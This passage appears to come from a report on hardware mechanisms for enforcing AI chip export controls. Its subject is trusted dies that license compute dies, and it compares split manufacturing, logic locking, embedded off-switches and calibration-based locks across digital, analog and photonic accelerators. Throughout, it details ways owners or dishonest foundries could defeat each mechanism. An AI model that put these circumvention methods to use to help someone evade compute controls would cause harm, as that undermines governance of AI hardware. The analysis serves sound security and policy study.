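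### A security die that buyers can leave out

By design, the 3D control plane does not satisfy the first premise. Valamehr and colleagues want the processor to have the same function, performance and cost whether or not the buyer orders a trusted die to go on top of it.

Valamehr and colleagues make the security die optional for economic reasons. They observe that only a small part of the market wants specialised security hardware. A manufacturer that put it in every processor would raise the price for all its other customers, and could lose them to a competitor that left it out. A processor made only for high-security customers would sell in such small numbers that its designers might have to settle for an old, cheap process, such as 500 nm when 45 nm was available. With an optional die, everyone buys the same modern processor, and only the customers who want the security pay for the second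 die, the extra cooling and the packages that fail in assembly.

For enforcement, the compute die must not work without the trusted die, because the owners a regulator most wants to restrict would decline an optional one. Every buyer would then have to take the trusted die and share its costs. For example, if 1 per cent of trusted dies failed in use, 1 per cent of accelerators, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, would fail with them.

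Chip companies would need a reason to accept this. A law could require it, or governments could offer an incentive. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that companies might add licensing if it let them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise block.

Making the compute die depend on the trusted die could also save silicon and power. In a 64-core design that Williams and colleagues describe, moving the network and the voltage regulators from the chiplets into an active interposer reduced the total silicon area by 18.5 per cent. Even with the security circuits included, the system used 3.2 per cent less power than an unsecured version. A manufacturer might choose this design for the savings alone, and its chiplets could not communicate without the interposer.

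The trusted die should depend on the compute die as little as possible, however much the compute die depends on it. Valamehr and colleagues treat this as a primary requirement, because an untrusted processor could otherwise sabotage its monitor by withholding a service. For instance, if the trusted die got its power through the compute die, the foundry could design the compute die to cut that power.

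### What the compute die could need

The compute die could depend on the trusted die in several ways. These differ in how an owner would replace what the trusted die provides and how a foundry would remove the need for it.

| What the compute die needs | Examples | What the owner could do | What the foundry could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Reset, power, clock | Supply the same signal from another source | Make the die ignore the signal or generate its own |
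| Information | Firmware, keys | Copy it from a working chip | Store it in the die |
| A function | Memory access, routing | Attach another chip that does the same job | Add the function to the die |
| Wiring | Upper metal layers, interposer connections | Work out the connections and have someone make them | Get the full design and make the whole chip |

Factory testing is a problem for all of them. Manufacturers normally test dies before packaging, because one bad die can ruin a package of expensive parts. The compute die has no trusted die beside it at that stage, so the test equipment has to supply whatever the compute die needs to run. The compute die may run slowly or only partly in this mode, but anyone who gets hold of the equipment could use it as a starting point for building a substitute for the trusted die. The designer could have the packaging firm disable the test mode by blowing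 a fuse on the compute die, but the untrusted foundry makes the fuse and could sabotage it.

### Reset, power and clock

The simplest kind of dependence is a permission signal. A processor does nothing while its reset signal is active, so the trusted die could hold the compute die in reset until a valid licence arrives. NVIDIA's H100 AI chip already has something similar. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's description, in which a component called the CEC device checks the firmware before allowing the processor to start.

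However, a reset signal is only one of two voltages on a wire, so an owner who can reach the wire can connect it to the voltage that lets the compute die run. A clock signal is a little more complicated, but a cheap oscillator can generate it.

Power is harder for the owner to replace. An accelerator that uses 700 watts at 0.8 volts draws 875 amperes, spread over a very large number of contacts. A small trusted die could not carry that much current. It would have to signal a separate voltage regulator to turn on, and the owner could send the same signal. Voltage regulators inside a trusted interposer would be harder to bypass because they would sit directly beneath the compute die's contacts.

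Nintendo relied on a permission signal in the console it launched in the United States in 1985. A lockout chip in the console exchanged a stream of numbers with a matching chip in each licensed cartridge. If the numbers were wrong, the console's chip reset the main processor about once a second, which made the game unplayable.

People found several ways around the lockout chip. Owners discovered that disconnecting one pin of the console's chip stopped the resets. Some unlicensed publishers sold cartridges that disabled the chip with a voltage pulse. Atari Games made its own version of the cartridge chip after getting Nintendo's program from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. A US appeals court upheld an injunction against Atari in 1992. The following year, Nintendo released a redesigned console without a lockout chip. It still ran the existing games, because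 the chip had only controlled whether the processor was allowed to run.

Still, most publishers bought licences from Nintendo. Because a company that sells games openly has to worry about lawsuits, a fairly weak lock can be enough to control it, but a clandestine AI project would not have that worry.

An owner would find it harder to fake a permission signal if the compute die checked it cryptographically. Edwards (2021), in *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation*, reports such a proposal by Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida. Each chiplet would stay inactive until it had verified its surroundings with a security module in the same package. It would also record how long it had run, so that nobody could resell it as new. This could work well if the foundry is honest, since a dishonest foundry could build chiplets that activate without the check.

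### Firmware and keys

The trusted die could instead hold information that the compute die needs, such as its firmware, and send it over at every startup. But an owner who intercepted the firmware once could run it on every chip of the same model. Encrypting the firmware differently for each compute die would prevent simple copying, but it would put the key and the decryption circuit on the compute die. A government with its own chip engineers might also be able to write replacement firmware.

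The compute die could refuse any firmware without a valid signature. Such checks can be very effective when the manufacturer wants them to be. From 2014, NVIDIA's graphics processors accepted certain firmware only if NVIDIA had signed it. Volunteers writing Nouveau, an open-source driver, could no longer raise the clock speed on new chips, so the chips ran far below their full performance. The volunteers overcame this limit only on later generations, for which NVIDIA released signed firmware they could use.

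The manufacturer can also undo its own restriction by mistake. In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Petrie warns that a single flawed release could leave chips unrestricted indefinitely, because owners can keep using it instead of installing the fix.

#### Intel's Management Engine

Intel's Management Engine is a small separate processor built into the company's chipsets. From about 2008, a PC without valid Intel-signed firmware for the engine either failed to start or shut down after 30 minutes. Some users distrusted the engine and wanted to remove it. In 2016 the researcher Trammell Hudson found that his laptop no longer shut down if he erased only part of the engine's firmware. Nicola Corna then wrote a tool, me_cleaner, that removed most of the firmware on many other machines.

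In 2017 the security firm Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turns the engine off soon after startup. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting at the request of PC makers, whose customers were evaluating it for a US government security programme. So the fourth premise failed too, because Intel had provided a way to do without most of the engine.

Neither method removes the engine completely, because it does some of the work of starting the computer. Users could remove the 30-minute shutdown because Intel had imposed it artificially, but they still needed the engine for startup. A trusted die that helped start the compute die would be similarly hard to remove. It would also have to keep doing something essential after startup, because a compute die in a data centre might run for months without a restart.

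### Memory access and routing

A compute die that can't reach memory or other chips on its own can't work alone, even if it has no lock. Williams and colleagues rely on this kind of dependence by making the trusted interposer the chiplets' only connection.

The owner of a finished package would have to detach the compute die from thousands of tiny contacts without damaging it, then mount it on a different interposer. This might be possible for one chip, but doing it for 10,000 would be very slow.

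Someone who diverted compute dies before packaging would avoid the hardest part and need only a substitute interposer. A trusted interposer is attractive because a country can make it on an old process, but other countries can use the same process to make a substitute. Published standards would also make substitution easier, since a standard link such as UCIe is designed to let a chiplet work with any compatible partner. A secret interface would take longer to imitate, but the foundry has the compute die's full layout and could probably work it out.

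The foundry could also put the missing function back on the compute die. Adding a memory controller or a network takes more design work and silicon than disabling a licence check. But these are ordinary parts of a processor, and many companies sell ready-made designs for them.

If the trusted die held a secret that unlocked data instead of the chip, the owner could not get that secret elsewhere. For example, an AI developer might encrypt a model so that only registered trusted dies could decrypt it. An owner who removed the trusted die would lose access to that model and could not regain it by building another chip. This would protect the model more than it would restrict the owner, who could still use the compute die to run or train anything else. The decrypted model would also have to pass to the untrusted compute die, which might leak it.

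### Split manufacturing

Chips have transistors at the bottom and several layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a trusted foundry adds the rest. The untrusted foundry can't sell surplus working chips because its wafers are unfinished. It also doesn't know the complete circuit, which makes it harder to insert a Trojan in a useful place.

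*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a white paper from about 2006 and a later programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. In one test, GlobalFoundries in Singapore acted as the untrusted foundry and IBM in Vermont as the trusted one. They made working 130 nm memory chips that ran as fast as conventional ones. Another group made a programmable chip at 65 nm.

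#### Recovering the hidden wiring

The foundry may be able to guess the missing connections, because design software places connected parts close together to keep wires short. Perez and Pagliarini collected the published attempts:

| Circuit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test circuits of up to 3,513 gates | Matching nearby parts | 96% of hidden connections correct on average |
| 94,249 gates | Matching parts using several design clues | 17% correct |
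| 94,249 gates | Logical solver | An equivalent circuit |
| 847,000 gates | Matching nearby parts | Under 6% correct |

The logical solver's result is the most worrying for governance, because a foundry could sell working chips without the original wiring if it found other wiring that does the same job. Solvers of this kind usually need a working chip to compare with, which a foundry could buy once the product was on sale.

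The low score on the largest circuit overstates its security. One method's shortlists contained the right connection 82 per cent of the time, and later attacks have improved. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network that was 1.12 to 1.21 times as accurate as an earlier attack and took less than 1 per cent of the time.

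An H100 has 80 billion transistors. At four transistors per gate, that would be about 20 billion gates, more than 20,000 times as many as the largest test circuit. But AI chips are very repetitive. Perez and Pagliarini raise the possibility that recovering one copy of a block would reveal all the others, and an H100 has more than 100 copies of its main processing unit. They also report that attackers can easily recognise regular structures such as memory, which takes up much of an AI chip.

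Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the security of split manufacturing is "still under debate". Studies are hard to compare because their circuits and measures differ so much.

#### Limits for AI governance

Hiding the wiring is useless if the foundry already has the circuit's netlist, the list of its parts and connections. Researchers who study this defence usually assume the foundry doesn't have it, because the chip's designer is trying to keep the design secret from the foundry. In AI governance, the designer and the foundry could be working together, perhaps for the same government, and would then already know all the wiring.

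The two foundries also need compatible processes. Splitting a chip at one of its lowest metal layers hides the most connections but requires the trusted foundry to line up very fine wires, which rules out much older equipment. Splitting higher up is easier but hides far fewer. On the 847,000-gate circuit, a split at the eighth layer leaves 1.2 per cent as many open connections as a split at the second. Foundries rarely cooperate like this, and Perez and Pagliarini found no industry-supported way to do it.

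Hiding the wiring in an interposer avoids the problem of matching processes. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, consider this more practical than splitting a single die, although they note that two early designs had high layout overhead. An interposer also hides far fewer connections, since most of a compute die's wiring stays inside the die.

Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, in *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation*, add switches to the interposer that scramble the connections between chiplets unless they receive the right key. For *N* connections, the scrambler has about *N* log<sub>2</sub> *N* switches, each with one key bit, so there are 2<sup>*N* log<sub>2</sub> *N*</sup> possible keys. But an attacker can remove the scrambler and try to reconnect the wires directly, which leaves only *N*! possible arrangements:

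| Connections | Possible keys | Ways to reconnect the wires |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 million | 40,320 |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

Even the smaller numbers overstate the difficulty if the attacker can test wires one at a time. Talukdar and colleagues designed the scrambler to stop people from stealing chip designs, and evaluated it on small signal-processing and encryption circuits. A compute die's foundry would know what each contact was for, so it would not have to guess.

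### Logic locking

Logic locking changes a circuit so that it works correctly only with the right key. In the simplest version, the designer adds gates that each take one ordinary signal and one bit of the key. Each gate passes the signal through unchanged if the bit is right, but swaps 0s and 1s if it is wrong, and the errors spread through the rest of the circuit. The foundry makes the locked circuit without being told the key, and the designer loads the key into protected memory afterwards. In a two-die package, that memory could be on the trusted die.

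#### Attacks on the lock

Attackers can find a 128-bit key without trying every possibility, which would take far too long. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, used a logical solver to choose tests that each ruled out many wrong keys. With the locked design and a working chip to compare it with, they recovered the keys of 418 of 441 locked circuits. Shen and Zhou, in *Double DIP*, describe the result as a successful attack on every locking technique that existed at the time.

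Designers responded with circuits in which each test eliminates only one wrong key. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) describes how attackers then broke these circuits through structural analysis, finding traces of the key in the arrangement of the gates.

These later locks would be a poor fit for AI chips even if nobody could break them. Each wrong key gives wrong answers on very few inputs, so that a test can eliminate only one wrong key. If a wrong key affects only one of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible values of a 64-bit input, a circuit that processes a billion random inputs a second will give a wrong answer about once every 585 years. An owner could therefore enter any key and still have a usable accelerator.

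Other designers have connected the lock to a standard cipher, so that finding the key would mean breaking the cipher. Aksoy and colleagues defeated one such design, which used AES, without breaking AES itself. They found where the cipher joined the rest of the circuit, removed the cipher, and used a solver to work out the fixed values it had been supplying. Their own scheme hides this join and resisted all the attacks they tried. On a large test circuit, two earlier cipher-based schemes took up to 11.6 and 59.8 times as much area as theirs.

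Surviving the known attacks is weak evidence that a logic lock is secure. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), which reports on a contest between designers and attackers of logic locks, describes a literature that alternates between new triumphs and announcements of "the end of logic locking". *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns against treating resistance to solvers as security, because an attacker may be able to find and remove the protective circuits.

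#### The shared key

All compute dies printed from the same masks have the same locked circuit, so they all need the same key. The trusted die would have to deliver that key to the compute die in every package. An owner who extracted it from one package could build a cheap chip that supplied it to all the others. The trusted die could encrypt the key differently for each compute die, but the compute die would still have to decrypt it before its gates could use it. The foundry would have made the decryption circuit.

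Knechtel and colleagues describe a version in which the trusted factory builds the key into the wiring it adds, and suggest the same approach could work in an interposer. The key would then be hard to change and would never cross a link as a message. But the owner could still take one interposer apart to read the wiring, and the trusted die could not withdraw the key when a licence expired.

### Embedded off-switches

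Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid the weakness of a single removable component. He proposes up to 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Each block runs its own licence cycle, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without disturbing the essential jobs they do.

That would be very slow for an owner with finished chips. If each block took ten minutes to edit with an ion beam, disabling half of them would take one machine about 35 days per chip.

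Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. Some would use no cryptography. Each of these would store 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know roughly half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so in each new request. At one guess a second, guessing them would take about a year.

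All of these protections assume that the foundry follows the design. An attacker with an ion beam has to edit each block on each chip, but a foundry can disable every block on every chip with one change to the layout they share. Using 10,000 blocks instead of one therefore adds little protection against a dishonest foundry. Petrie relies on design audits and on imaging a sample of finished chips to catch such changes.

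A trusted die protects the licence check from the foundry but gives the owner a single component to attack. Combining it with blocks embedded in the compute die would not necessarily provide the advantages of both, because the untrusted foundry would still make the blocks. The combination makes more sense if the foundry would print surplus dies but would not alter the design. Surplus dies would not work without licences because they would contain all the blocks, and the keys could stay on the trusted die, where the foundry could not access them.

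A foundry that is willing to alter the design can get around every kind of dependence on the trusted die, given enough time and engineering effort. A new mask set costs roughly one to two million dollars at 28 nm and well over ten million at the newest nodes. The foundry could easily recover that by selling 10,000 unrestricted accelerators at tens of thousands of dollars each. The redesign and manufacturing would also take months and involve many people, any of whom might report it. A government with its own foundry and chip designers could avoid that risk by designing an accelerator that doesn't need a trusted die.

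## Analog, photonic and mature-node compute dies

The more a compute die can do by itself, the easier it is to design an accelerator that doesn't need a trusted die. A photonic die needs electronics to supply its numbers and read its results, and some companies already put those electronics on a separate die. An analog in-memory die needs similar electronics but usually contains them. A digital die made on an older process needs only memory and a host computer, both of which are easy to buy.

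### How a photonic processor divides the work

Most photonic AI processors multiply a matrix of weights by a vector, which is a list of numbers. They do this in five steps:

1. A laser supplies steady light.
2. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn the input numbers into voltages. Modulators use these voltages to set the strength or phase of the light in each channel.
3. The light passes through a grid of optical components that apply the weights. Many designs use Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, shift the phase of one half and recombine them. The size of the shift determines how much light leaves through each exit.
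4. Photodetectors turn the light into electric currents, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn the currents into numbers.
5. Digital electronics store the results, apply the steps that the optics can't do, and prepare the next vector.

Lightmatter's Mars chip has the clearest published division of work between a photonic die and an electronic die. *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration* (Ramey, 2020) describes a 150 mm² photonic die on a 90 nm process, stacked with a 50 mm² electronic die on a 14 nm process. The photonic die does little besides multiplication, while the electronic die contains the analog interfaces to the optics, the memory and the logic for the non-linear steps.

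Lightelligence's PACE also has two dies. Its photonic die has more than 16,000 components and sits face to face with a 28 nm control chip, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), by Liu, Hua and colleagues at Lightelligence. TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* places the modulators and photodetectors on the photonic die. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* explains that the input numbers start in on-chip memory and pass through DACs on their way to the optics.

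Lightmatter's 2025 processor has six dies in one package. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists four photonic dies and two digital control dies, and Liu and colleagues report that the control logic is 12 nm. The converters may no longer be on the control dies, because Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that each photonic core contains all the analog mixed-signal circuits it needs to operate. If these include the converters, the photonic dies exchange ordinary digital data with the control dies.

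| Part | Usual location | Could an old-process trusted die supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | A separate component | No, because silicon emits light very poorly |
| Modulators, weights and detectors | Photonic die | No, because these do the computing |
| Data converters | Electronic die in Mars, probably photonic die in Lightmatter's 2025 processor | Yes, but they would use more power |
| Memory and digital logic | Electronic die | Partly, because the die would be very large |

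The trusted die could control a separate laser, but this would make the compute die only weakly dependent on the trusted die, as would controlling the power supply. Mars needs only a 50-milliwatt laser, and an owner could buy another one.

Making Mars's entire electronic die at a trusted 90 nm foundry looks impractical. By the square rule, its area would grow from 50 mm² to about 2,070 mm², more than twice the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Memory and analog circuits shrink less than logic does, so the actual area would be smaller, but probably still too large. At 28 nm, which sufficed for PACE's control chip, the same rule gives 200 mm². A country with a trusted 28 nm foundry could therefore make the entire electronic die, while one with only a 90 nm foundry would have to make just the converters and have the rest made elsewhere.

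Photonic AI processors are still rare, so this kind of dependence would not yet cover much of the world's computing power. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the 2025 processor as research for the future and says the company is now focused on connecting chips. Lightelligence has continued with a larger processor, the Tianshu card. The card has a 128 × 128 optical matrix and its own light source, and it plugs into a standard server slot, according to Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026).

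### The data rate for Mars

Mars has 64 DACs and 64 ADCs, uses 8-bit numbers and processes a billion vectors a second. A trusted die that held all 128 converters would therefore handle

- 64 × 1 byte × 10<sup>9</sup> per second = 64 gigabytes a second going in
- another 64 gigabytes a second coming out.

The total of 128 gigabytes a second equals the bandwidth of an H100's PCIe connection. Loading the matrix's 4,096 weights would add another 64 gigabytes a second if the chip changed the matrix after every 64 vectors.

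A 90 nm die could move this much data. At 1 Gb/s per wire, the inputs and outputs would each need 512 wires, well within what an interposer can provide.

#### Power

The converters themselves are more demanding. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, estimate a converter's power as

power = energy per step × 2<sup>bits</sup> × conversions per second

Each extra bit of precision doubles the power a converter uses. An 8-bit converter at a billion conversions a second needs energy for 256 billion steps a second.

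Old processes can reach this speed. In the mid-2000s, National Semiconductor sold 180 nm 8-bit ADCs that took a billion samples a second and used about 0.8 watts each. Sixty-four of them would use about 51 watts. A newer design on a 90 nm process should need far less. At 0.1 picojoules per step, for example, the 64 ADCs would use 1.6 watts, and the DACs would use another 1.6 watts if they were equally efficient.

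Ramey reports that the whole Mars chip uses under 3 watts, so even 3.3 watts for the converters would more than double its power. An AI server could easily supply and cool a few extra watts per chip, but the increase would weaken the case for using photonics. Zhu and colleagues find that converters and modulators will dominate a photonic processor's energy use unless designers run them more slowly, lower their precision or reuse each converted number many times.

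#### Larger chips

The same calculation works for any square photonic core. A core with *N* inputs and *N* outputs does 2*N*<sup>2</sup> operations on each vector (a multiplication and an addition for every weight) and moves 2*N* bytes. The trusted die therefore has to handle

data rate in bytes per second = operations per second ÷ *N*

| Processor | Matrix size | Operations per second | Data rate |
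|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 64 × 64 | 8.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 128 GB/s |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 128 × 128, four cores | 6.55 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 512 GB/s |
| A photonic chip as fast as an H100 | 128 × 128, many cores | 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 15,500 GB/s |

The figure for Lightmatter's 2025 processor assumes one byte per number and would double with two. The hypothetical chip in the last row would need five times the data rate of an H100's memory connection, and even the H100's rate would be very demanding for an old-process die. Larger matrices would lower the required rate. Lightmatter's team told Dumé that their design could grow to 512 × 512, which would cut the rate to about 3,900 gigabytes a second. The designer could also share the converters among many trusted dies.

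PACE needs a much lower data rate, less than 3 gigabytes a second in each direction, with a new vector every 3 nanoseconds. Dumé explains that each of its 64 inputs is a single bit, light or dark, and that the electronics compare each result with an 8-bit threshold to produce another bit. But PACE solves optimisation problems by repeatedly sending its results back through the optics, so its low data rate does not mean that a language model could run at the same rate.

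At the other extreme, *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (Kovaios, Roumpos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental chip that ran four channels at up to 60 billion symbols a second each. Its accuracy on a simple flower-classification task was 93.3 per cent at up to 30 billion symbols a second but fell to 83.3 per cent at 60 billion. Even these speeds are not completely out of reach for an older process, since Fujitsu made 65 nm ADCs around 2010 that took 56 billion samples a second, but using large numbers of them would take a great deal of power.

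### Converters as a source of dependence

A trusted die with the only converters in the package could enforce a licence by stopping conversion. It could also measure the chip's work by counting vectors. The photonic die in Mars has no memory for intermediate results, so every vector has to pass through the converters on its way in and again on its way out, and each vector accounts for 8,192 operations. Unlike a digital compute die, this kind of photonic die could not do extra work internally without sending data through the trusted die. Nobody has built such a counter, so this is an inference from the chip's design.

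Some photonic processors would give the trusted die even more information. Zhu and colleagues describe designs that send both matrices through high-speed modulators, because attention in modern language models multiplies two matrices that both keep changing. In these designs, the trusted die would convert the weights as often as the inputs.

#### A second optical path

A photonic die has couplers that bring in light from a laser or optical fibre, and the foundry could add an extra one to bypass the converters. An owner could then modulate light with outside equipment, send it through the extra coupler, and collect the results from another. An inspector might notice fibres attached to a package that should have only one light source, but would need physical access to the package.

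#### Substitute converters

An owner could also try to replace the trusted die with other converters. For small or slow chips, this is routine laboratory work. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an off-the-shelf 40-channel DAC and a commercial programmable-logic board to control its photonic chip. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system with nine optical inputs and three outputs, built into a standard rack unit.

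Replacing 128 fast converters in a finished package would be much harder. Liu and colleagues explain that PACE's electronics sit micrometres from the optical components, which limits the stray capacitance that slows signals. An owner who substituted ordinary circuit-board converters would probably have to run the photonic die far more slowly. An owner with access to an old-process foundry could have a matching converter die made, as with a substitute interposer.

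#### Converters on the photonic die

The foundry could remove the dependence entirely by putting the converters on the photonic die. GlobalFoundries offers a 45 nm process that combines optics and transistors. Lightmatter's 2025 design suggests that a company might do this for ordinary engineering reasons, not to evade controls. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) goes further and proposes an electro-optic ADC that replaces much of the converter with standard photonic components. It would perform 8 billion conversions a second, using 2.32 picojoules for each.

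A photonic die with its own converters would still need digital memory and control. But it would accept ordinary digital data, which the owner could supply from almost any programmable chip with enough connections.

### Analog in-memory computing

Analog in-memory chips calculate inside a grid of memory cells, with input voltages on the rows and output currents on the columns. In a 2023 *Nature Electronics* paper, Manuel Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM described one of the most complete examples, a single 14 nm die with 64 cores, each holding a grid of 256 × 256 weights. The chip stores the weights in phase-change memory cells, whose conductance depends on how much of their material is crystalline. To program a weight, the chip sends a pulse through the cell, measures the conductance, and repeats until the value is close enough to the target.

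Each core has its own converters and digital circuits, and an on-chip network connects the cores. The compute die therefore needs very little from any other die. It can run a whole neural network layer by layer if the weights fit.

A designer could move the converters to a trusted die, but about 33,000 analog connections would then have to cross between the dies, because the chip's 64 cores have 16,384 columns in total and as many rows. At one connection every 40 micrometres in each direction, these would cover about 53 mm². Modern packaging could manage this, but the small currents would pick up noise on the way. The data rate would be a lesser problem, since dividing the chip's peak speed of about 63 trillion operations a second by 256 gives roughly 250 gigabytes a second. The only benefit of the move would be to make the compute die depend on the trusted die.

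A foundry could easily reverse such a change. It makes the memory cells on top of an ordinary transistor process, so it already has what it needs to put converters beside them. Photonic foundries have a stronger reason to leave the electronics on another die, because optical components are large and many photonic processes offer few or no transistors.

The trusted die could instead control the programming of weights, so that an owner could not load a new model without it. But phase-change memory keeps its contents when the power is off, so a chip could keep running an already loaded model after the licence expired. This control would restrict training more than inference, because training changes the weights constantly. A trusted die could also supply the unusually high voltages that flash-based designs need for programming, but so could any suitable power circuit.

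### Mature-node digital dies

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), used in its data centres from 2015, shows that a digital die made on an older process can work with little support from a companion die. The chip, which Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google described in detail in 2017, has one 28 nm die with 65,536 multipliers, 28 megabytes of working memory and its own connections to external memory and a host computer. Its peak speed is 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 22 of these chips would match the peak 8-bit speed of one H100.

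The TPU depends on its host for instructions, but almost any server can act as the host. Its external memory was ordinary DDR3, the type then used in PCs. None of the parts it needs would give a trusted die any special control.

High-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators use to store weights and intermediate results, is harder to replace. It consists of several memory dies stacked on a base die, and three companies make nearly all of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that future stacks with their own processors could copy the memory's contents and check a sample of the accelerator's calculations. They consider this memory promising because it is difficult to manufacture and all leading accelerators use it. A trusted foundry could perhaps make the base die, which all the data would pass through.

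A mature-node digital die can work without high-bandwidth memory if the owner accepts slower results. Suppose a language model has 70 gigabytes of weights and the chip reads them all to produce each word for one user. An H100, which reads memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take about 23 milliseconds per word. The first TPU, at 34 gigabytes a second, would take about two seconds. An owner could recover much of the speed by dividing the model among many chips, each with its own ordinary memory.

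An AI chip doesn't even need external memory. Groq's first AI chip, made on a 14 nm process, has about 230 megabytes of memory on the die and no connection to external memory. Holding the same 70 gigabytes takes more than 300 of these chips, but each one has everything it needs to compute.

For a mature-node digital die, a designer would therefore have to create the dependence by removing something the foundry could easily have included.

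### Calibration data

Analog and photonic dies also need information about their manufacturing errors so that the electronics can correct for those errors. PACE uses lookup tables to translate each number into the DAC setting that gives the correct optical result. Liu and colleagues report that these tables, combined with temperature control, give the chip an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Lightmatter actively stabilises each of the roughly one million photonic elements in its 2025 processor.

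Petrie and Aarne suggest using this kind of information to stop an accelerator from working after tampering. The chip's protective enclosure would contain a PUF, and its key would decrypt either the firmware or the accelerator's "tuned coefficients". Opening the enclosure would change the PUF and destroy the key. They warn that a sophisticated adversary would need to get the firmware only once to unlock every device, and that one employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

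#### Settings that work on only one die

Coefficients that differ from die to die would limit the damage from such a leak, and recent measurements show that photonic dies differ enough. In *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*, Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026) compared two programmable photonic processors of the same design by measuring the phase shift that manufacturing had left in each chip's 72 adjustable interferometers. The phase shifts of interferometers in the same position on the two chips differed by an average of 0.53 radians, or about 30 degrees.

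A phase error of 0.53 radians would ruin most calculations. In an interferometer meant to send half its light to one exit, it changes that share from 50 per cent to about 25 or 75 per cent. That shift of about 25 percentage points is far larger than the steps of about 0.4 per cent that an 8-bit number can distinguish.

However, the two chips' phases differed by less on average than the 1.57 radians expected if they were unrelated, so a table leaked from one die would still give an owner a head start in calibrating another.

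#### Measuring the settings again

The same experiment shows the weakness of this approach, because Arnal Martínez and colleagues measured all the phases on both chips. When they corrected one chip's phases to match the other's, the share of differing bits in the two chips' outputs fell from 44.5 to 29.1 per cent. The remaining differences came from other imperfections, such as uneven beam splitters and optical losses. This is encouraging for identifying a chip, since an impostor would have to copy all of these imperfections. An owner who only wants to compute has an easier job, because they only need settings that make each chip accurate enough, even if the chips still behave differently.

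The manufacturer must also be able to calibrate every chip it sells at a reasonable cost, and an owner with the same procedure and equipment could do the same. If a chip has a million elements and each needs 1,000 readings of 100 microseconds, calibrating them one at a time would take about 28 hours. With 100 test stations, an owner could calibrate 10,000 chips in under four months, and measuring several elements at once would be faster.

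The tuning procedure is therefore the secret that matters, and Petrie and Aarne's warning about firmware applies to it too. A leak could help an owner unlock every chip, even if each had different coefficients. The compute die's designer and foundry would probably know much of the procedure already.

The coefficients themselves could also leak in bulk. At two bytes each, a million coefficients take up 2 megabytes, so a manufacturer's records for 10,000 chips would fit on a 32-gigabyte memory card. The trusted die could avoid creating such a record by doing the calibration itself and never exporting the results.

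#### Reading the settings off the wires

Even then, the trusted die would have to use the coefficients, and an owner who could measure its output might recover them. Arnal Martínez and colleagues give the total phase of an interferometer as

total phase = phase from manufacturing + phase applied by the electronics

An owner running their own neural network knows the total phase each weight should produce. They can measure the phase the electronics apply and subtract it from that total to find the manufacturing phase. One pass through the whole grid would be enough, apart from measurement noise.

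This attack is easiest if the trusted die sends the settings to the compute die as digital data, since a hostile foundry could build the compute die to record them. It is harder if the trusted die produces the analog voltages itself, because the owner would have to probe thousands of tiny connections. Calibration data therefore adds the most protection when the trusted die also has the converters. An owner who wanted to replace the converters would then have to build working ones before recalibrating the chip.

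#### Settings that go out of date

Calibration data also goes out of date, so a stolen copy would become less useful over time. The conductance of phase-change memory typically falls in proportion to a small power of time. With an exponent of 0.05, a cell programmed a minute ago would lose nearly half its conductance over the next year. Applying one correction to the whole grid removes most of the effect, but not all of it, because individual cells drift at slightly different rates.

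A trusted die could keep measuring the drift and supply new corrections only while the licence was valid. After the licence expired, the chip would gradually lose accuracy instead of stopping at once. An owner with test equipment could also measure the drift, and might have months to work out how before the errors became serious.

#### Training around the errors

The owner may not need accurate calibration if the neural network can be trained to tolerate the hardware's errors. Liu and colleagues describe training models with low-precision arithmetic so that the models stay accurate on noisy photonic hardware. In 2022 Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues trained networks directly on imperfect optical, electronic and mechanical systems, so that the networks adapted to each system's actual behavior.

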